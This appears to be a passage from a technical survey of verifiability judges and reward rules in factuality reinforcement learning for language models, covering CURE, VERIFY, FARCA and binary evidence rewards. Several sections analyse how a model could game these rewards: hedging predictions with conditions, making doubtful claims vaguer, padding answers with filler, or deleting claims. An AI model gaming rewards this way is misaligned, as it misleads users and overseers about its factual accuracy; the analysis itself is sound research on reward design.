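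VERIFY fact-checks only the units it labels as facts or claims. The other types are instruction, data format (such as code, equations and tables), meta statement (such as a disclaimer), question and "other". A unit doesn't have to be complete or precise to count as a fact or a claim. In the graphics-card example that accompanies the splitting prompt, "The difference is relatively small" is labelled a claim, and the statement that one card has "a slight edge" over the other in memory bandwidth is labelled a fact. Neither includes a standard for what counts as "small" or "slight".

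The example about Zhejiang Huafang Pharmaceutical shows how much stricter Listing 3 is than VERIFY. VERIFY would check all 22 units in the example, 13 facts and 9 claims. If the rewriting step had already replaced "the company" with the company's name, a literal reading of Listing 3 would accept nine of the facts, such as the founding year and the location. It would reject the other four facts for phrases such as "leading", "rich history" and "state-of-the-art", and it would reject all nine claims.

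VERIFY's second step is meant to repair incomplete units. Its rewriting prompt says to look for pronouns, words such as "this" and "those", unidentified things such as "the event", and partial names. This list is more concrete than the first criterion of Listing 3, but both omit dates and conditions. The repairs don't always succeed. In one of the prompt's own examples, "The victim had previously suffered a broken wrist" becomes "The Syrian refugee victim had previously suffered a broken wrist", which follows the instructions but still doesn't identify the victim.

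VERIFY assigns its undecidable label only after the search, and the label covers both unclear units and clear ones that lack evidence. Listing 3 avoids mixing the two because it excludes evidence. A precise claim about an obscure company's average sale correctly passes, whether or not any document gives the figure.

The two approaches also differ in what they count as verifiable. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues say that the claim that two named graphics cards have a "relatively small" difference in bandwidth is verifiable, but Listing 3 would probably reject it. This difference is another reason to doubt that the prompt was part of the pipeline they published.

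### Trying the criteria on difficult claims

The verdicts in this table come from a literal reading of the criteria. A language model might produce different verdicts for some of these cases. The claims about Huafang's employees and its factory are invented.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The war lasted four years | Not verifiable | It doesn't identify the war |
| Zhejiang Huafang Pharmaceutical has 300 employees | Verifiable | It names the company, and no criterion requires a date |
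| The price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more | Not verifiable | It speculates without a condition |
| The price of gold could drop if demand for gold jewelry disappeared | Verifiable | It states a condition |
| Huafang will open a factory in Leipzig in 2030 | Not verifiable | It predicts without a condition |
| If Huafang gets a permit, it will open a factory in Leipzig in 2030 | Verifiable | It states a condition |
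| Gold is suitable for consumer electronics | Not verifiable | It doesn't define "suitable" |
| Gold is more suitable for consumer electronics when it is cheap | Verifiable | It implies a measurable tendency |

The prompt works well for the first claim. But a strict judge would also reject "The war ended in 1945 with Japan's surrender", even though the date and Japan's surrender identify the war.

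The undated claim about employees is a more serious problem, because the number of employees changes from year to year. The first criterion covers "entities and references", and a judge could interpret this broadly enough to include times, but nothing in the prompt encourages that.

SAFE extracted the third claim in the table from the answer about gold but dropped its condition. The prompt happens to catch this claim because "could" marks it as speculation. It would not catch the claim about the net worth of the top 1% in the U.S., which lacks a date and source but looks like an ordinary fact.

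The claim about gold passes once its condition is restored, although almost no evidence could refute it. If demand for gold jewelry disappeared and the price fell by 1%, the claim would be true. If the price stayed the same or rose, a defender could still say that it *could* have dropped, and refuting that would require showing that a drop was impossible. Almost any article about the demand for gold might seem to support the claim, so a verifier would probably label it correct. The original answer gave a range of 20–50%, which a checker could at least compare with analysts' estimates.

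The claim passes because the fourth criterion allows a conditional claim if the judge can assess its plausibility, even if no evidence could settle whether it is true. The criterion would therefore allow the counterfactual about the Haymarket bomb, which Song and colleagues would exclude as a hypothetical.

The conditional factory claim is harder to test than the plain prediction, because if the permit never arrives, nobody can find out what would have happened. Yet under this rule the conditional claim passes and the plain prediction fails, so a model trained against this judge could learn to add an "if" to its predictions to pass.

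It makes sense to treat "more suitable" differently from "suitable" because a comparison doesn't require a cut-off. A person can check whether one stone is heavier than another with only a scale, but to check whether a stone is "heavy", they also need to know what weight counts as heavy. This works only if the claim makes clear what it is comparing. Liu and colleagues' prompt for finding incomplete claims includes, as one of its demonstrations, the claim that training a model from scratch requires more data. They class it as incomplete because it doesn't specify more than what. Under Listing 3, "more" would count in the claim's favour because it implies a direction.

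The criteria can also conflict on a single claim. "If the war had lasted longer, bread prices would have doubled" fails the first criterion, because it doesn't identify the war, but satisfies the fourth, because it states a condition. The prompt doesn't specify which criterion takes priority, so two judges could follow it carefully and still disagree.

Even Liu and Wang's own example claims don't always satisfy it. The demonstration they use to teach the model to write claims begins "Pech Merle is a significant prehistoric cave in France, famous for its rock art". "Significant" is one of Listing 3's three examples of unacceptable evaluative language. A lenient judge would presumably overlook this, but a strict one would penalize the model for copying its training examples.

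### What the judge cannot know from the claim alone

Judging the claim by itself has a clear advantage in CURE because it tests the claim in the form the verifier will later receive, without the question or the answer. The model also writes its own claims, with no separate extractor, and its instructions require each claim to be understandable without the question or the rest of the answer, so a claim that doesn't identify its subject is the model's error.

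The judge can't distinguish a claim that nobody could check from one that the question would clarify. It would therefore reject the false claim about the series hydrogen, lithium and boron as unverifiable, without detecting the error.

The prompt also fails to catch ambiguity from shared names. The claim about Ann Jansson's medal names a person and an event, so it passes no matter which Ann Jansson the answer meant. Gunjal and Durrett's method would have a model recall whether several people share the name, but Listing 3 discourages this by instructing the judge to focus solely on the information in the claim.

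CURE has a second judge that partly makes up for this. It compares each claim with the reasoning the model wrote beforehand, and marks the claim as unfaithful if it adds information, leaves out something critical or changes the meaning. This could catch a condition or date that was in the reasoning but is missing from the claim. It can't catch an omission if the reasoning lacks the same information. In this judge's worked example, a model tries to name the fastest heavy metal song and claims that "the song" came out in the 1990s and is considered a classic. The example marks this claim as faithful because the reasoning contains the same statement. Neither the claim nor the reasoning identifies the song, so the verifiability judge has to reject the claim.

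### Simpler checks

Rules can do part of this work without a language model. *Trusted Source Alignment* (2023), an early example, used rules to detect dangling pronouns, meaning pronouns that refer to nothing in the claim. Such a rule catches "She won the best actress award" but misses "The company was founded in 2018", which contains no pronoun. It also can't detect when a claim has lost a condition or date.

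DecomposeRL, from May 2026, removes claims with fewer than two named entities (names of people, organizations, places and so on). The count is a crude measure of specificity, but it does drop when a name is missing, as when "the company" replaces "Zhejiang Huafang Pharmaceutical". Unlike Listing 3, this filter gives the same result every time.

Applying each check by hand to the 22 Huafang units shows how much they differ:

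| Check | Units kept as extracted | Units kept after restoring the company's name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FactBench's type labels | 22 | 22 |
| No dangling pronouns | 22 | 22 |
| Listing 3, read literally | 7 | 9 |
| At least two named entities | 2 | 3, or 4 if dates count as entities |

The rule about named entities removes several claims that anyone could check, such as "Hangzhou is a city". One of the two units it keeps unchanged is that Hangzhou has a rich history in eastern China, which Listing 3 would reject as evaluative. The rule is also a poor fit for science and medicine. "Pure water boils at 100 °C at a pressure of one atmosphere" is precise and easy to check, but it doesn't name any person, place or organization. The rule would also remove both gold claims that Listing 3 accepts.

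### How well model judges agree with people

Liu and Wang report no comparison between their verifiability judge and human annotators, and neither the FactBench preprint nor the VeriFact paper tests the prompt, so its accuracy is unknown. Liu and Wang show that an early stage of training raised the verifiability of the model's claims on FactBench questions. But Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct judged the claims both during training and in this evaluation. The improvement shows that the model learned to make claims that Llama judges verifiable, and people might not agree that its claims became more verifiable.

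The closest available evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested how well seven language models, including the three in VeriFact, find incomplete claims and missing links. All seven agreed poorly with the combined human labels, with kappas from 0.12 for Gemini 1.5-Flash to 0.48 for Llama 3.3-70B. Individual annotators agreed much better with the combined labels on completeness, with an average kappa of 0.73, though this is somewhat inflated because each annotator's votes contributed to those labels. The models could also compare each claim with the original answer, an advantage CURE's judge lacks. The smallest open model had 32 billion parameters, four times as many as CURE's judge.

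Models with similar kappas can make very different errors. DeepSeek-R1-32B and the largest Qwen 2.5 model both had kappas of about 0.32 to 0.33, but DeepSeek found only 34% of the faults that people had marked, while Qwen found 84%. To have the same kappa, Qwen must have flagged many more claims that people considered fine. As a filter, DeepSeek would let most of the faulty claims through, whereas Qwen would discard many good ones. A test of Listing 3 would therefore need to report both kinds of error.

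Ni and colleagues' results are more encouraging because their method outperformed human experts when a model's repeated answers agreed. But CURE's judge produces only one answer, and its task includes checking whether a short claim is complete, not just whether a sentence contains a verifiable fact.

CURE's judge could be tested directly on data that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues have already released. Their annotators judged which units were verifiable and self-contained, which is close to the question the judge has to answer. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because a judge that accepted every unit would be right 82.6% of the time. Suppose a judge accepted 95% of the 3,690 units that both annotators approved and rejected half of the remaining 777 (these rates are invented). Its accuracy would be only slightly higher, at about 87%, and nearly a third of the units it rejected (about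 185 of 573) would be ones that both annotators had approved.

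## Filtering, gating and down-weighting claims during training

A judge's opinion that a claim is unverifiable affects training only through the reward. The reward can exclude the claim, give it less weight, or count it in full and penalize answers that contain too many such claims. These rules create different incentives to write clearly, and some penalize vagueness only slightly.

### How CURE uses the check

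In CURE, Liu and Wang's training method, a model reasons about a question, lists its claims with a confidence for each, and writes an answer from the claims it is confident about. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model this format. Training then continues with GRPO for "feasibility", DPO for the confidences, and GRPO again for factuality. Both GRPO stages use the verifiability check.

In the feasibility stage, a well-formed output earns

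$$r = r_{\text{rel}} + r_{\text{ver}} + r_{\text{faith}}$$

and a malformed one earns −1. (The paper prints the two conditions the other way round, so that malformed outputs would earn the sum. This is evidently a slip, since the text describes the format as a hard constraint.) $r_{\text{ver}}$ is the share of claims that the judge considers verifiable, and $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the share that match the model's reasoning. The relevance score $r_{\text{rel}}$ is either 1 or 0. To set it, the judge writes its own answer to the question and decides whether the model's answer is better.

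If an answer wins this comparison and has ten claims, eight verifiable and nine faithful, it gets a reward of 1 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.7. Making one more claim verifiable adds 0.1. The reward does not depend on whether the claims are true.

The last stage does use correctness labels. If $z_k$ is the label of claim $k$, a rollout with $N$ claims earns

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - 0.6)$$

provided that its format is valid and that its scores for relevance, verifiability and faithfulness all exceed 0.7. Otherwise it earns −1. A claim labelled correct therefore adds 0.4, and one labelled incorrect subtracts 0.6. Because relevance is either 1 or 0, an answer that loses to the judge's own answer always fails, however good its claims are.

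This rule accepts or rejects whole rollouts, not individual claims. If 80% of a rollout's claims are verifiable, the rollout passes, and the labels of the unverifiable 20% still count in full.

### One rollout under four rules

The table shows the reward under four rules for an example rollout with ten claims that passes on format, relevance and faithfulness. All four rules subtract 0.6 per claim, as CURE does. Eight claims are verifiable, six true and two false, and the verifier labels these eight correctly. The other two are under-specified. In the last column, one of the six true claims has also lost its context, so only seven claims are verifiable.

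| Rule | Both under-specified claims get a 1 | Both get a 0 | Three under-specified claims, all get a 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count every claim | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| CURE's gate | 2.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Give under-specified claims half weight | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Exclude under-specified claims | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

In the first column, counting every claim gives 8 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 2.0. CURE's gate gives the same result because 8 out of 10 exceeds the 0.7 threshold. Exclusion leaves six true claims and two false ones, which gives 1.2. It is the only rule whose result doesn't depend on the two unreliable labels. With the gate, those labels can change the reward by 2 points, as much as with no check.

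The gate affects the reward only in the last column. Seven out of ten is 0.7, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the reward drops from 2.0 to −1. A single verdict from the verifiability judge changes the reward as much as three wrong correctness labels would.

Mistakes by the judge can therefore cause a rollout to fail even when all its claims are verifiable. Suppose that a rollout has ten verifiable claims and that the judge wrongly rejects each one with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The rollout fails if the judge rejects three or more, which happens about 7% of the time. At an error rate of 20%, this rises to 32%. Longer lists are safer, because a rollout with 20 claims still passes if the judge rejects five of them. At the same 20% error rate, it fails about 20% of the time.

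The gate can also give a very poor answer a lower reward for passing than for failing. If the verifier labels only four of ten claims correct, a rollout that passes the gate receives 4 − 6 = −2, while one that fails receives −1. In a group that contained both, GRPO would favour the rollout that failed. This may not matter much in practice, because a model that knows little about a question can get a higher reward than either by making fewer claims, since a single false claim lowers the reward by only 0.6.

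### When an extra claim raises the reward

Suppose that a model is deciding whether to add a claim that has a probability $q$ of being labelled correct. In CURE's last stage, the expected change in reward is

$$0.4\,q - 0.6\,(1-q) = q - 0.6$$

so the claim is worth adding if $q$ exceeds 0.6. For a specific claim and an accurate verifier, $q$ is just the probability that the claim is true. The rule then works as intended, because the model should leave out anything it is less than 60% sure of.

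For an under-specified claim, $q$ depends on how lenient the verifier is. If the verifier accepts 90% of such claims, each one adds 0.3 on average, whether or not it is true. A specific claim that the model is 50% sure of loses 0.1 on average, so the model would gain by making it vaguer. CURE's gate only limits this strategy, since it allows two unverifiable claims in an answer with ten claims and five in an answer with 20.

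Halving the weight of an under-specified claim changes its expected gain to $(q-0.6)/2$. The sign stays the same, so a claim that was worth adding at full weight is still worth adding. Any positive weight has this limitation. Excluding the claim makes its expected gain zero.

The penalty per claim, which Liu and Wang call $\epsilon$, equals the break-even probability. They tried six values from 0 to 1 and plotted accuracy against recall, measured as coverage of a reference list of facts. A penalty of 0.6 gave the best overall trade-off. At 1.0, a correct claim earns nothing and an incorrect one loses a full point, so the model has no reason to say anything, and its recall fell.

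### What CURE achieved

These are the accuracies, in percent, of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on two benchmarks after each stage. LongFact tests detailed answers about a specific subject, and Biography tests accounts of people's lives.

| Stage | LongFact | Biography |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 74.5 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.1 | 51.5 |
| Feasibility | 83.7 | 49.2 |
| Confidence | 89.8 | 64.7 |
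| Factuality | 90.2 | 65.9 |

On FactBench, accuracy was 78.1% after the feasibility stage, 82.5% after the confidence stage and 84.4% at the end.

The feasibility stage raised verifiability, faithfulness and relevance, as scored by its own judge, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points on LongFact and 2.3 on Biography. Some decline is unsurprising because the stage doesn't reward truth. Clearer claims may also have exposed errors that the verifier had missed when the claims were vague, in which case the lower figure would be closer to the true accuracy. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and differences this small could be partly due to chance.

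The confidence stage brought the largest gains on Biography and FactBench, although its preference pairs contain the same claims with different confidences. A likely reason is that CURE drops claims with a confidence below 0.8 when it writes an answer. If the accuracy figures cover only the remaining claims, as they seem to, better confidences would raise accuracy even if the claims the model generates were no more accurate than before. The last stage, which contains the gate, added 0.4 to 1.9 points.

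None of Liu and Wang's ablations isolates the effect of checking verifiability. The ablations compare ways of training confidence, numbers of rollouts and values of $\epsilon$, but every reinforcement-learning variant starts from a model that has been through the feasibility stage. No run drops the verifiability score, changes the 0.7 threshold or excludes unverifiable claims one by one. Liu and Wang argue, plausibly, that unverifiable claims would add substantial noise to the factuality reward, but they don't measure how much noise the check removes.

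The comparison with other methods also has problems, because the claims are collected differently. VeriScore extracts claims from the other models' finished answers and is supposed to skip unverifiable ones, while CURE's own list of claims goes straight to the verifier. This could make CURE look worse, because its unverifiable claims are counted, or better, because its claims don't pass through an extractor that might drop their context.

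Liu and Wang report that CURE's accuracy is 13.6% higher than that of Chen and colleagues' method on LongFact and 39.9% higher on Biography, in relative terms. They copied the competing scores from the earlier paper, and the two papers don't seem to measure accuracy in the same way. Both start from Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, but Chen and colleagues report that it scores 60.0% on LongFact and 25.9% on Biography before further training, while Liu and Wang report 74.5% and 45.7%. The 39.9% is therefore not a like-for-like comparison. From these starting points, Chen and colleagues' method gained 19.4 and 21.2 percentage points, and CURE gained 15.7 and 20.2. CURE's smaller gains don't show that it is worse, because gains are harder from a higher start.

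### Leaving unverifiable claims out

Chen and colleagues exclude unverifiable claims at extraction. Their reward counts only the claims that VeriScore extracts, so an excluded claim affects neither the number of supported claims $F$ nor the total $T$. For the rollout in the table of rules, the precision term $F/(T+1)$ is 6/9, or 0.67. If VeriScore also extracts the two under-specified claims, the term rises to 8/11 (0.73) when both are labeled 1 and falls to 6/11 (0.55) when both are labeled 0.

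With this term, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if $q$ exceeds the current value of $F/(T+1)$. The required probability is 0.67 for this rollout but about 0.9 for an answer that is already very accurate, so the model has little incentive to add doubtful details to such an answer. CURE's threshold, in contrast, stays at 0.6.

Exclusion works only if the extractor can identify the claims it should leave out, and it can't do this reliably. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, about one in eight VeriScore claims got a different verdict when given its full context.

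Even perfect exclusion would not stop a model from padding its answers. Chen and colleagues trained models with different parts of their reward and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's answer to the untrained model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
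| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and answer quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Adding the detail term improved both factuality measures but made the answers worse. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more true but general statements that had little to do with the question. These statements are verifiable, so they would pass a verifiability check. The quality term handled this problem better, and the model behind their main results uses only the precision and quality terms.

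*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from Baidu, keeps doubtful labels out of the data that trains a reward model. A verifier first uses Wikipedia to label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The reward model is then trained only on supported and refuted claims, in a ratio of two to one. During reinforcement learning, however, it estimates a probability of truth for every claim that an extractor finds in a rollout, and the reward is the average of these probabilities. If the extractor outputs an under-specified claim, the reward model still scores it, although it was trained on no examples of undecidable claims.

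### Counting an undecidable claim as half an error

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use a weight of one half in FactBench's hallucination score:

$$H = \frac{U + 0.5\,D}{\sqrt{V}}$$

$U$ is the number of unsupported units in an answer, $D$ is the number of undecidable ones, and $V$ is the total number of units that VERIFY checks. The score was designed to select prompts for the benchmark by finding the ones that drew the worst answers from chatbots. It was not designed as a training reward.

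For an answer with 25 units, of which three are unsupported and four undecidable, $H$ is (3 + 2)/5 = 1.0. If better rewriting let the verifier confirm two of the undecidable units, $H$ would fall to 0.8. Because the denominator is the square root of the number of units, long answers score worse than short ones with the same error rate. Doubling every count would raise $H$ from 1.0 to 1.41.

The weight can affect which model looks better. On FactBench's moderate prompts, Llama 3.1-405B has lower precision than the 70B model but a better hallucination score, 0.70 against 0.71, probably because its extra undecidable units count only half. The difference is tiny, and the square root may also have contributed.

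Using $-H$ as a reward would discourage detail much more than CURE's reward does. Adding a claim to the 25-unit answer would raise the reward only if the claim were expected to add less than about 0.1 to the numerator, since $\sqrt{26}$ is just 0.1 larger than $\sqrt{25}$. The model would have to be about 90% sure of a specific claim before including it. An undecidable claim adds 0.5 to the numerator, so including one would always lower the reward for this answer.

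### Weighting a label by its evidence

A fixed weight treats every doubtful claim alike. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, instead estimate how far to trust each label by removing evidence and checking again. The verifier first gives the claim a score $r$ between −1 (contradicted) and 1 (supported). The system then deletes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim, and the verifier gives a new score $r'$. If the score hardly changes, the original judgment may have come from the verifier's general expectations rather than from the evidence. The weight is

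$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{|r - r'| - 0.16}{0.2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and 0.16 is the median change in a calibration sample. The claim contributes $w\,r$ to the reward, which averages these contributions over all the claims. Some invented scores show how the weight behaves:

| Evidence for the claim | $r$ | $r'$ | $w$ | $w\,r$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sentence supports it | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
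| Several sentences support it | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| No sentence mentions it, and the verifier rejects it | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.31 | −0.28 |

Xie and colleagues also trace each claim back to the tokens it came from and give those tokens their own training signal, $(1-w)A + w\,r\,|A|$, in place of the rollout's single advantage $A$. If $A$ is −0.5, the first claim in the table gets about +0.40, so training makes it more likely despite the poor answer. The second gets −0.16 because its low weight keeps it closer to $A$.

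This weight catches some under-specified claims and misses others, because it measures whether a verdict depends on the evidence, not whether the evidence is about the right person or company. If a search for "The company was founded in 2018" finds several companies that fit, deleting one sentence changes little, and the claim gets a low weight. But the verdict on Ann Jansson's medal may rest on a single sentence about the other Ann Jansson. Deleting it would change the score sharply, so the wrong label would get nearly full weight.

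It also gives low weights to some labels that deserve high ones. The deletion changes little when a well-known fact appears in many sentences or when an invented detail appears in none, so the penalty for the invented detail is weak. No label loses all its influence, because the lowest possible weight is 0.31.

Xie and colleagues first tested the idea on reasoning for 100 questions. For all three verifiers, the labels that changed most when the key sentence was deleted were also the most accurate. In training, setting every weight to 1 lowered the average score on four factuality benchmarks from 25.4 to 24.4. This drop is modest support for using the weights. The ablation used one model with 3 billion parameters, the benchmarks mostly call for short answers, and the training questions came with relevant Wikipedia passages, so no search for evidence was needed. FARCA also scored 63.2 on a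 mathematics benchmark, against 53.2 for ordinary GRPO. More reliable factual labels don't obviously explain this gain, so the two training runs may have differed in some other way too.

### Judging the whole answer at once

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* scores the whole answer instead of extracting claims, so it doesn't have to decide how to weight each claim. A verifier reads the question, the answer and up to eight passages of evidence. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the evidence, and 0 if it finds any. A statement such as "The company was founded in 2018" keeps its context because the verifier also sees the previous sentence, which names the company. Statements that the evidence doesn't cover don't lower the reward.

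Adding a claim can never raise this reward. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of contradicting the evidence, an answer with 10 claims gets a reward of 1 about 60% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims about 36% of the time. The safest answer is therefore one that says almost nothing. A separate penalty for moving too far from the original model prevents this, but when the researchers set that penalty too low, the model produced very short, uninformative answers.

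With a suitable penalty, the binary reward cut Qwen3-8B's average share of incorrect claims on two long-answer benchmarks from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for a VeriScore reward. The two rewards differed more in their effect on general quality. The model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* uses both rewards as its reinforcement-learning baselines.

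Leniency towards undecidable claims doesn't explain the result by itself. The researchers also tried a version that split answers into claims and rewarded the share that the evidence did not contradict. The model learned to write true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. A yes-or-no reward based on VeriScore, with a cut-off at 0.5, also hurt quality. The researchers conclude that judging the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit both matter.

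The disadvantage is that the reward doesn't show where an error is. An answer with one false claim out of 20 gets a reward of 0, the same as an answer with 15 false claims. If every rollout for a prompt contains at least one error that the verifier detects, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### The error that a filter discards

The main objection to filtering is that an unverifiable claim can contain a real mistake. In Liu and Wang's example of the series hydrogen, lithium, boron, the model claimed with 0.99 confidence that the series starts with the first three elements in the periodic table, which the question shows to be false.

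The series skips every second element, so the next three items are nitrogen, fluorine and sodium. The model got the pattern wrong, and its later claims about "the series" will probably also be wrong and lack the same context. A filter that excludes such claims one by one could therefore remove all evidence of the error, and each claim would get a reward of 0 instead of −0.6.

As printed, this answer has only one claim, which is unverifiable, so its share of verifiable claims is zero and CURE's gate would give it −1. The objection applies more strongly to longer answers. If the same claim appeared alongside nine verifiable ones, the answer would pass the gate, and the claim would get whatever label the verifier happened to give it.

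Excluding a claim is a smaller mistake than mislabelling it. Under CURE's reward values, a claim should receive 0.4 if it is true in context and −0.6 if it is false. Excluding it gives 0, which is off by 0.4 or 0.6, whereas a wrong label is off by 1 and can reward a false claim. This is a good reason to exclude claims whose context is unavailable. In training, however, the question and the full answer are always available, and a correct label is better than exclusion.

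A stronger reply, specific to CURE, is that the check can expose errors instead of hiding them, because the model writes its own claims. If the judge rejects "The series starts with the first three elements", the model can learn to write "The series hydrogen, lithium, boron consists of the first three elements in the periodic table". The verifier can then label that claim false, and the last stage will penalize it. But the model could also delete the claim, which would raise the verifiability score just as much. If two of ten claims are unverifiable, repairing both makes the verifiable share 10/10, and deleting both makes it 8/8. Liu and Wang don't report how often their model did each.

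In most other pipelines, a separate extractor writes the claims and the model can't directly fix what the extractor leaves out, so it makes more sense to restore the context first and exclude only the claims that are still unclear. In the periodic-table example, adding the three elements from the question is enough. Rewriting introduces its own errors and requires another model call for each claim, but it catches mistakes that exclusion would miss. The binary reward gets the same benefit without that extra call because its verifier always sees the question. The verifier would still need to retrieve a passage that lists the elements in order.

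### The incentive to write unscored filler

If the reward ignores unverifiable claims, a model could replace its doubtful statements with vague ones. Suppose the model assigns a 40% probability to the claim that police killed two demonstrators at the McCormick plant. With CURE's numbers, making this claim lowers the expected reward by 0.2. Writing instead that the violence at the plant "left a deep mark" does not change the expected reward, because that claim is unverifiable.

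Omitting the statement also leaves the reward unchanged, so under exclusion filler is neither penalised nor rewarded. The model gains from filler only if another part of the reward favours fuller answers, as a judge of overall quality might. Even then, a trivially true claim is usually a better choice, because it earns 0.4 and an unverifiable one earns 0. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found padding with general truths, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes superficial, obviously true statements from a model trained with VeriScore. Neither paper reports a large number of unverifiable claims, but their measurements would mostly have missed them because they count only claims that an extractor classifies as verifiable.

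The binary reward provides the best available test because it does not penalize any undecidable statement. On biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6 after training, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims, which in this evaluation include those the evidence failed to support, fell from about 21 to 5. The model could have kept many of the unsupported claims without penalty, but it dropped them. Its answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, yet the judge preferred them about as often as before, which would be surprising if the model had replaced the missing claims with filler.
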